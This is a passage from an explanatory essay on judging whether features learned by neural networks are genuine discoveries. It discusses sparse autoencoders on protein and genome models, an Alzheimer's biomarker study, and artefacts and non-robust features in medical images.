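Researchers should state how much computing time a definition may take and how long they will search for one. To test the search, they could hide a few features with known short definitions among the learned ones and see whether it finds those definitions. If the search finds a short, accurate definition of a learned feature, and specialists can use that definition, the feature is a rephrasing. If it finds none, that is evidence of novelty only to the extent that the search found the definitions of the hidden features.

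## Features that match no existing label

In biology, researchers can use sparse autoencoders to isolate thousands of a network's features at a time, then compare each one with public databases on proteins and genomes. Most of the features match no entry. An unmatched feature may not be a discovery, though, because a database can lack a label for something that biologists know well.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

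A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a layer's numbers into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers by adding up fixed directions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of the layer's numbers x, b is a constant, the z's are the entries in the longer list and the d's are directions. A unit is one position in that list. Each unit has a fixed direction, d, and an activation, z, that varies with the input and is usually zero.

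In the classic version, training adjusts both halves to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the layer's activations. The second term penalises activation, so the autoencoder uses few units for each input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

Suppose a layer has two numbers and an autoencoder has three units, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's numbers are 1.2 and 1.6, the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly by setting the first two activations to 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. It can also set the third activation to 2 and leave the others at zero. The penalty favours the second option, so a combination that often appears in the data tends to get a unit of its own. (Each direction has length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder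 could avoid the penalty by making directions longer and activations smaller.)

Training uses no labels, so a unit can respond to something nobody has named. Researchers interpret such a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

An autoencoder can also miss a new feature. In the earlier example, heart rate has a variance of 99 in the layer, and an unmeasured pattern that determines the label has a variance of 1. An autoencoder that ignores the pattern still reconstructs 99 per cent of the variance and incurs a smaller penalty. Finding no unit that looks new is therefore only weak evidence that the network learned nothing new.

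### Matching units to a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids. ESM-2, a protein language model, learned to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version that represents each amino acid with 320 numbers in each of six layers. They trained autoencoders with 10,240 units per layer on 5 million proteins.

They took their labels from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database of proteins, and used 433 kinds of annotation. Some mark single sites, such as the place where a protein binds another molecule. Others mark domains, which are distinct functional or structural parts of the chain. To score how well a unit matches an annotation, they used

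F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the unit's active positions that have the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled positions where the unit is active, but this works badly for domains. One unit was active at only two positions in a kind of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else. Its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the unit is active anywhere inside it. The unit found every such domain in the test set by that rule, and its F1 rose to 1.

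A unit matched an annotation if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The best layers gave these results:

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches | Different annotations matched |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder units | 2,548 | 143 |
| The layer's own 320 numbers | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder units from a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The last row is good evidence that ESM-2 learned the matched patterns during training. Autoencoders trained on the shuffled copy still produced hundreds of units that each respond to a single type of amino acid, but none that matched a Swiss-Prot annotation.

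If the 2,548 matches are all different units, they make up about 25 per cent of a layer. Simon and Zou write that fewer than 20 per cent of units across layers have a Swiss-Prot label. The two figures may differ because 2,548 comes from the best layer, or because the method counts a unit once for each annotation it matches. Either way, at least three quarters of the units have no label.

A unit can match a label that describes it only partly. For example, three units matched the same annotation, a barrel-shaped domain found in one family of transport proteins. One was specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to barrel-shaped domains more broadly. In another group, each unit responded to a slightly different place near the active site of kinases, a large family of enzymes. These units distinguish features that the database groups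 under one label, so the matched units could also include new features.

Simon and Zou also selected autoencoders in a way that favoured known biology. They trained 20 for each layer and kept the one whose units best matched the annotations. This is sensible for showing that the method works, but it could have excluded an autoencoder with more unfamiliar units.

### What the unlabelled units respond to

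Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to describe units without relying on these annotations. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen units, they gave Claude database records of proteins that activate the unit to different degrees and had it write a description of the unit. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the unit. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and predictions were hardly better for units with good Swiss-Prot matches than for the rest.

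Many unlabelled units seem to respond to things biologists already have words for. One, for example, responds to a spiral structure built from repeats of six amino acids, which is called the hexapeptide beta helix but has no annotation in Swiss-Prot. Claude wrote each description from existing database records, and it also saw such records when it made its predictions. A unit that Claude describes badly is therefore a better candidate for something unknown, although it may also be noise.

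Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. One unit responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active in one protein that had no Nudix label but does contain the pattern, according to InterPro, another database. A second unit's activity revealed a missing domain label in the same way. Units can therefore help complete a database, but the patterns in these cases were already known.

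In a third case, one unit is active next to the sites where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Swiss-Prot marks these sites in one protein that activates the unit but not in others, so Simon and Zou propose binding sites for those others. They say the proposal still needs validation, and they report no laboratory test of any unlabelled unit.

Three units in ESM-2 respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it appears at every third position, as it does in collagen. Raising their activation at one glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Raising the activation of units that respond to any glycine had no such effect. ESM-2 therefore seems to use the three units, but biochemists already knew about the repeat in collagen.

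Other protein studies have also produced candidates. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats units that predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies a model that predicts how well small antibodies withstand heat. The model's units picked out amino acids known to stabilise the antibodies, and others that nobody had characterised, which the researchers call candidates.

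Laboratory data support some of the labelled units. Deep mutational scanning experiments measure the effects of many different mutations on a protein. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* counted the positions at which a mutation lowers the activation of a labelled unit, and found that mutations with higher counts did more damage in such experiments. The same comparison would work for an unlabelled unit. If mutations that lower its activation also consistently damage the protein, the unit probably responds to something the protein needs, even if nobody has yet identified it.

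### Reading individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Simon and Zou take the gap between 46 matches for the layer's own numbers and 2,548 for the autoencoder's units as strong evidence for this. But the autoencoder has 32 times as many units as the layer has numbers. The gap is much smaller in percentage terms, with matches for 14 per cent of the numbers and at most 25 per cent of the units. The autoencoder did cover far more annotations, 143 against 15, though some of this advantage also comes from having more units.

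The scoring may also have put the layer's own numbers at a disadvantage. Simon and Zou rescaled each number so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, then counted it as active above a threshold. A number that becomes strongly negative at a binding site would therefore count as inactive there. A fairer test would score high and low values separately and include the neurons inside each layer, since the 320 numbers are only the layer's output.

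If individual neurons turn out to be readable, researchers could compare them with databases directly, without worrying about what an autoencoder failed to reconstruct or whether a second autoencoder would have produced the same units. But they would still have to find out whether a neuron that matches no label responds to something unknown.

### A virus unit in a genome model

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, trained on genomes from all domains of life. The Arc Institute built it with several partners, including Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes how the team trained autoencoders on a late layer and found units for genes, common protein shapes, and the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Goodfire reports that many units matched known concepts but gives no total to compare with InterPLM's. The team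 found many of these units by starting with a known concept and looking for a unit that responds to it, which cannot reveal an unknown concept.

The best-studied unit responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It is also active on spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as part of their immune system. The unit stayed active when researchers scrambled the spacers, so it was not recognising particular viral sequences there. It was probably responding to the surrounding repeats. The label "prophage" therefore describes the unit only approximately.

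*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the unit on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, its signal scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. So a unit that looks like a clean match in a few well-studied genomes can fit much less well in others.

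Lindsey and colleagues also examined 305 regions that at least two DNA models had flagged as viral but that overlapped no annotated prophage. They reviewed the genes in each region by hand:

| Judgement | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA, or probably so | 47 |
| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 |

The 22 likely viruses are probably real ones that are missing from the annotations. One of them, flagged by 14 models, contains eight genes for a virus's head and ten for its tail. But the 22 make up only 7 per cent of the flagged regions. Many of the others probably contain different kinds of mobile DNA that resemble viruses, which the models misclassified as viral. In neither case had the models found an unknown kind of sequence.

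Other databases have gaps too, because annotation is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading collection of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025. To add an entry, researchers must find protein regions that share a function, then align them to find the pattern they have in common.

### Units that merge or split concepts

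The penalty on activation can also produce units that match no label even though everything they respond to has one. Suppose two known features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always occur together with equal strength. Two separate units would need a total activation of 2, 1 for each feature. One unit that points halfway between the two directions needs only 1.41, so the autoencoder merges the two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a method that only tries to rebuild the data cannot reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

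The same arithmetic applies when one feature implies another. The word "lion" always starts with L, so an autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by using the "lion" unit to represent the initial letter too. The "starts with L" unit then stays inactive on "lion". It responds to words that start with L except for a few, and no sensible label describes that pattern, although the letter and the words are familiar.

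A large autoencoder can also divide one concept among many units. Each unit may respond to only part of what a label covers and score too low to count as a match. Researchers can check for this by testing groups of units together. If five unlabelled units jointly match a known domain, they don't count as new features.

### Units that change from run to run

An autoencoder's units also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They matched the units in each pair to maximise overall similarity, and counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction). The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their units on Pythia 160M, a small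 language model, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a larger autoencoder.

The share of units found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained. With nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of each one's units still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders that use an activation penalty, as InterPLM's do, were more consistent than those that keep the K largest activations.

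Shared units were easier to describe on average, but the unshared ones are not all noise. One unit, found in only one of two runs, responded clearly to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a layer, not a complete list of the features the network uses. This seems right, and it means that the number of unlabelled units is a poor measure of how many new things a network has learned.

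A unit that recurs in several runs is a better candidate for follow-up, because it is less likely to be an accident of one run. But a unit that doesn't recur could still respond to something real, so a better test is to describe the pattern the unit seems to respond to and measure it directly in the data, without the unit.

### Interpretable units in untrained networks

A unit can also be easy to interpret even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what activates each autoencoder unit, then tested whether the description helped the model recognise words that activate the unit. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks. As a control,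 they replaced each word's input with fresh random numbers, and the scores fell close to chance.

Units in random networks tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment, while units in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. Similarly, the shuffled copy of ESM-2 had units for single amino acids but none for domains or binding sites. Text and proteins contain regularities, and even a random network preserves some of them.

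Comparison with an untrained network matters most for unlabelled units. InterPLM's control showed that a unit matching a complex labelled domain is hard to get from random weights. When there is no label to compare against, researchers need to train the same kind of autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network and see whether similar units appear. If they do, the pattern may still be real, but the network didn't have to learn it.

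### The case for using autoencoders to find unknowns

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in several comparisons with simpler methods. In one, which covered 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used autoencoder units did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activations. In another, which covered 500 concepts, simple prompting beat autoencoders at both detecting a concept and making a model write about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave autoencoders lower priority.

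Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these results don't count against autoencoders as tools for discovery. In every task, the researchers chose the concept in advance. An autoencoder is bound to do poorly on such tasks because its reconstruction of a layer contains less information than the layer itself. But a classifier can only find the concept it was trained to detect, such as basketball players. When researchers don't know which concept they need, an autoencoder gives them a list to choose from.

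In one example, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the units that best predicted how much attention a headline received, and had a language model describe each one. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful. Researchers can then label headlines directly for the concept in a description and test whether it predicts attention. This test doesn't use the unit, so an unreliable unit does little harm.

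This strong argument addresses much of the worry about units that change between runs, but it works less well for the strangest units. Researchers can label headlines only for a concept that someone has described, so they can't run the final test on a unit that nobody can describe.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense, to mean that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand. They note that the concept may be well understood once revealed. For example, a researcher might know what surprise is without knowing that it affects how many people click on a headline. In the terms used earlier, this is a new use. Their argument therefore supports autoencoders as a way to find new uses, but gives little evidence that autoencoders find concepts nobody has.

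### DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease

The best-known medical example is also a candidate for a new use. When cells die, they release fragments of DNA into the blood. Some positions on the DNA carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The biotechnology company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA sequences and their methylation, then built a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published jointly with Prima Mente in January 2026, investigates how the classifier works.

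The main data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them with Alzheimer's. The team first used probes and found that Pleiades encodes both the methylation and the length of a fragment. To find out what the classifier uses, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and estimated how much each unit affected the diagnosis. Nine units accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine units' activations correlated strongly with fragment length.

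This surprised the team, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length. It is less surprising that Pleiades encodes length, since *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* lists generating realistic DNA fragments among the model's tasks, and those fragments need realistic lengths. The nine units also show how an autoencoder can split one quantity across several units, which might have looked like nine new features if counted separately.

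Fragment length has a well-understood physical basis. In cells, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from being cut. About 147 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) wrap around each spool, and the linking DNA brings the total to about 167. The team found that Pleiades represents fragments near these two lengths differently from others, which fits this biology.

They then built a simple model without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than 147 base pairs, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 measurements chosen at least 90 times. For comparison, they put measures of methylation and of the fragments' cell types through the same procedure. The test set was 25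 people from a separate cohort:

| Measurements in the model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The most useful comparison for novelty is between methylation alone and methylation with fragment length, where the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.84. This suggests that fragment length adds information, but 25 people is a very small sample. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, the AUC would be based on only 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, with the same few people appearing in many pairs. The interval for fragment length starts barely above chance and overlaps widely with the one for methylation. Because both models were tested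 on the same people, an interval for the difference between them would be more informative, but Goodfire doesn't give one.

The methylation model may also be a weak baseline. The team built it from simple statistics in the same 354 regions, so its failure doesn't show that the best published methylation markers would fail. The AUCs don't show how much of Pleiades' performance comes from fragment length, because they measure how well the simple models predict the diagnosis, not how closely those models match Pleiades.

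The fragment-length result also doesn't carry over to Parkinson's disease, where the final model had an AUC of 0.51. This could mean that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, as Goodfire suggests, or that the model works badly on new groups of people.

Whether a feature counts as new depends on what it is compared with. Fragment length plausibly adds new information to a list of methylation and cell-type measures, but cancer researchers already use the lengths of DNA fragments in blood to detect tumours. The claim is best described as a new use of a known measure, and Goodfire's phrase, a "novel class" of biomarkers for Alzheimer's, is fair if read that way.

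Even the claim of a new use is provisional. Goodfire says that nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's and cites two reviews of DNA fragments in neurological disease, but reviews can easily miss a small study or a recent preprint. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability leads to discoveries, and Prima Mente has one in showing that Pleiades works. Confirmation by an independent group would therefore matter more than usual, though these interests don't make the result wrong.

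Goodfire acknowledges that the sample is small and that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. In January 2026 it said validation in larger groups was under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK and that it detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89 per cent success. That success rate is for Pleiades as a whole, so it can't confirm the role of fragment length. To test that role, researchers would need to fix the 11 measurements and their weights, then apply them to a much larger group whose blood samples were handled in the same way for patients and healthy people.

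## Telling new knowledge from artefacts of the data

An artefact is a predictive pattern that comes from how people collected or simulated the data, not from what they were studying. For example, DNA fragment length might separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people only because clinics handled the two groups' blood differently. The false associations that Attia and colleagues listed as a possible explanation for their ECG results could also be artefacts.

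An artefact can pass all the tests described so far. Suppose a study combines 100 patients from a specialist centre, 90 of whom have a disease, with 100 from a general clinic, 10 of whom have it. A network that only recognises the hospital can diagnose 180 of the 200 correctly. If the known features don't help, the hospital adds about 0.53 bits of new information. A genuine sign of the disease that separated patients equally well would add the same amount, because the formula for new information doesn't take into account why a pattern predicts the target. Within either hospital, though, this network gives every patient the same answer, so its AUC there is 0.5.

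### Where artefacts come from

Equipment and hospitals leave traces in the data. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting such problems, lists scanner identity as a documented shortcut in predicting hip fractures. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that predicted pneumonia by learning which hospital each X-ray came from.

Laboratories usually process samples in groups, and small differences in chemicals, temperature or delay can leave a shared mark, called a batch effect, on each group. If most patients' blood is in one batch and most healthy people's is in another, a network can tell patients from healthy people by recognising the batch. Delay is an obvious worry for DNA fragments, because blood cells that burst while the tube is waiting release long pieces of DNA.

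Simulators have their own quirks. The quark-gluon network lost nearly all of its lead over a short formula when physicists switched simulators.

The selection of cases can be the worst source of artefacts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* concludes that most of the performance of networks trained this way came from such differences.

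### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling showed how easily a network can predict something that an image couldn't plausibly reveal. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they trained networks to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of joint disease. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans from ResNet18, a small standard image network. These scores are modest, but the mug shot network reached only 0.625 from photographs alone.

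Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes networks that predicted from knee X-rays whether people ate refried beans or drank beer. The networks relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and the researchers say that they "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". If people near one clinic eat more refried beans than people near another, recognising the clinic helps to predict who eats them. A network could even learn the year of an X-ray. Correcting for these cues had little success, because a network that could no longer use one would learn another that it had previously ignored.

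Some of the beer result may come from a confounder, a third quantity related to both the image and the target, rather than from an artefact in the strict sense. Men tend to drink more beer than women and have larger knee bones, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from sex. Bone size is a real property of the knees, but it is not evidence of how beer affects them.

The targets are absurd, so nobody would mistake these results for discoveries. But if the target had been a disease, readers could easily have taken an AUC of 0.73 as evidence of a new sign.

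### Recorded race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social, political and legal construct. Radiologists generally believed that it was almost impossible to identify from an image. On three collections of chest X-rays, from about 209,000 patients, the networks had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Networks trained on one collection still had AUCs of at least 0.91 on the other two.

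The team then tested possible explanations one by one. For some, they gave a model only the suspected quantity. For others, they removed it from the images or restricted the set of patients:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone | At most 0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal findings | 0.91 to 0.95 |
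| Breast density and age | Both together, without the mammogram | 0.61 (0.81 from mammograms) |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Several of these at once | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Networks also predicted race well when all the images came from one machine or one hospital. In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When one filter left only fine detail, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still predicted race well.

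This search was thorough, but it leaves some explanations open. The poor result for body-mass index doesn't exclude body shape, because the index is a crude summary of it and an X-ray shows much more about where the fat and muscle are. The paper also lists an AUC of only 0.75 after training on data with equal disease rates, but doesn't discuss this result in its main text. The balanced dataset may have been too small, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

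### What researchers have found since

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict race from heart ultrasound videos and varied how strongly age or sex correlated with race in the data. In one version, 80 per cent of White patients were male and 80 per cent of the others were female. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across versions. At its highest, it was about the same as the AUC for age or sex, which suggests that the networks were predicting race by recognising age or sex. However, race was much harder to predict from ultrasound than from X-rays, so this explanation may not fully apply to X-rays.

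*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced part of the signal for race to how staff took the images. *RadDiff* (2026) compared chest X-rays of White and Asian patients and attributed race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. Its method describes differences between sets of images in words, which helps identify possible confounders but doesn't show how much of the AUC each one explains.

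*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that networks predicting race from heart MRI scans focused mainly on fat under the skin and on image artefacts. They stayed accurate after the researchers removed the heart from the images, and did worse on images cropped tightly around it. Lee (2025), in *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans*, puts the highest accuracy at 96 per cent. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, predicted recorded race or ethnicity without images, from vital signs alone, with an AUC of 0.74, which rose to 0.78 when they matched patients by age.

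A network trained to diagnose disease encodes race much less clearly than one trained to predict race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) could read race from diagnostic networks with an AUC of only 0.64. On X-rays from another hospital, cropping the image to the lungs lowered this AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57, but the AUC for diagnosis also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. Probably either some useful diagnostic information was outside the lungs or the black edges caused problems.

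Nobody has fully explained the original AUCs. The best-supported explanations are a mixture of recording technique, illness and body composition, so it would be a mistake to treat race prediction as the discovery of a new anatomical feature.

### Patterns that people can't see

The filtered X-rays looked like noise to radiologists but still contained a useful signal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that networks also rely on such patterns in ordinary photographs. The paper studied adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to make a network give the wrong answer.

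Let y be 1 for one kind of image and −1 for another, and let f be a feature scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly above 0

f is robust if the average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) is also above 0

where δ is any change small enough to be allowed. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

Suppose the brightness of each pixel in a 10,000-pixel picture varies randomly and independently by about 1 unit. Every pixel is also 0.02 units brighter in pictures of cats and 0.02 units darker in pictures of dogs, a difference nobody could see. But the sum over all the pixels shifts by 200 units, while its random variation is only about 100, so the sum identifies the animal 97.7 per cent of the time. Changing every pixel by 0.04 units towards the other animal's pattern reduces accuracy to 2.3 per cent. By the definitions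 above, the feature scores 0.89 before the change and −0.89 after it.

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered a picture of, say, a dog very slightly until a network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set. To a person, the new labels simply looked wrong. They trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels:

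| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every picture of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. The last row is the most convincing result. If every dog is relabelled as a cat, a network that learns the visible features will call real dogs cats, which lowers its accuracy. The fresh network must therefore have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered pictures.

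Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label version on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the imperceptible patterns were right 59 per cent of the time on tissue slides, where chance was 11 per cent, and 82 per cent of the time on pneumonia X-rays, where chance was 50. The team also trained networks to resist small changes, which makes them rely mainly on robust features. They then tested them on images with added noise, blur and similar damage:

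| Images | Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Resistant to small changes | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Resistant to small changes | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The imperceptible patterns therefore seem to help on familiar images and hurt on damaged ones. But the images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so it's unclear how much they would help or hurt on full-size images from another hospital.

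### Discovery or fault?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some of these patterns could be scientifically useful. Buckner points out that many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so they see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise depend on interactions spread along the whole chain that are too complicated for anyone to grasp. Buckner sees a case for using such patterns if they let scientists predict and control folding.

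Buckner also warns that a useful pattern can be an artefact. A lens flare helps to locate the light source in a photograph, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the scene. Buckner used to get migraine auras while cycling through one forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The auras predicted the forest perfectly, but they weren't a feature of it. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. The trace a scanner leaves in an image is a nuisance to a doctor but useful to an engineer who wants to identify the scanner.

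Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the patterns are faults. They built images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them in several ways. They report accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with ordinary images. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, networks trained on non-robust features scored 0.645 when training used labels, 0.141 when they learned to remove noise from images, and 0.074 when they learned to match altered copies of the same image. Networks trained on robust features scored at least 0.775 in all three cases. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

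This is good evidence that the patterns are less general than visible features. They could still be real, because Li and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels, and a network trained another way may not learn a real pattern that doesn't help with its task.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that the patterns come partly from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap. Tiny changes to many features can then add up to a large error in the network's reading of another. On this view, a fresh network can learn from the altered pictures because they contain scrambled pieces of useful features. Gorton and Lewis found in toy models that more overlap made networks easier to fool, and that training networks to resist attacks reduced the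 overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether this training reduced overlap, and they say that adversarial examples still have no accepted explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use predictive features and others are plain errors, so one explanation may not cover them all.

We can't reliably tell whether a pattern is a discovery by whether people can see it. People easily see a clinic's marker on an X-ray, which has nothing to do with the knee, but miss real contrasts in a bird's plumage. Fragility isn't a reliable sign of an artefact either, since blurring a photograph of the night sky removes real stars. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that the patterns predict well on new pictures from the same collection, but a trace left by a hospital would too, so separating discoveries from artefacts requires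 other tests.

### Testing on other people and other instruments

The usual first test is to try the network on an independent cohort, a group of people from somewhere else. This can rule out patterns found only at the original hospital or laboratory, but not patterns that both places share. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed with portable machines, traces of those machines in the images will predict severe illness at any hospital. The COVID-19 study warns that networks can use the same shortcuts on outside data, and the networks that predict race passed this test without anyone knowing what they had detected. A network can also fail the test after learning a real sign, because the sign may be rare or look different in the second group.

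Recording the same patients with a different instrument is a better test for equipment artefacts than moving to a new hospital, which has different patients and may use the same instrument. The two hospitals in Duffy and colleagues' study mostly used the same make and model of ultrasound machine, which could have helped their networks to transfer. But a second instrument can't correct for a biased choice of patients or for confounders such as age. And a pattern that disappears isn't necessarily an artefact, because the second instrument may be unable to record it.

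### Negative controls

A negative control repeats the analysis in a setting where the proposed explanation can't be true. One example is predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays. Another is hiding the part of the image that should matter and checking whether the network still predicts accurately.

*Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* (2026) used such controls on a network that predicts whether a patient will need the other knee replaced within five years. The network scored 0.837 on a measure similar to AUC, compared with 0.675 for the routine clinical record. Blanking out leftover markings on the X-rays changed the score by less than 0.001, so those markings explain almost none of its performance. The network still scored 0.800 with the joint itself blacked out, so the joint isn't essential. This control doesn't show what the network uses instead, which may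 be the shape of the leg, the soft tissue, or some trace of how staff took the image.

A network can also pass a control and still rely on an artefact. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found that hiding parts of the image exposed shortcuts in chest X-rays but not in glaucoma detection. Shortcuts can be harder to see in glaucoma detection because a network may look at the right part of the eye but use the wrong feature there. Some of the detectors tested for *SHORTKIT-ML* made the opposite error and reported shortcuts in data that had none.

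A simple control for a proposed new feature is to check whether it also predicts the hospital, the machine or the year of the recording. If it does, researchers should test whether it still predicts the disease among recordings that match on all three.

### Intervening on the feature

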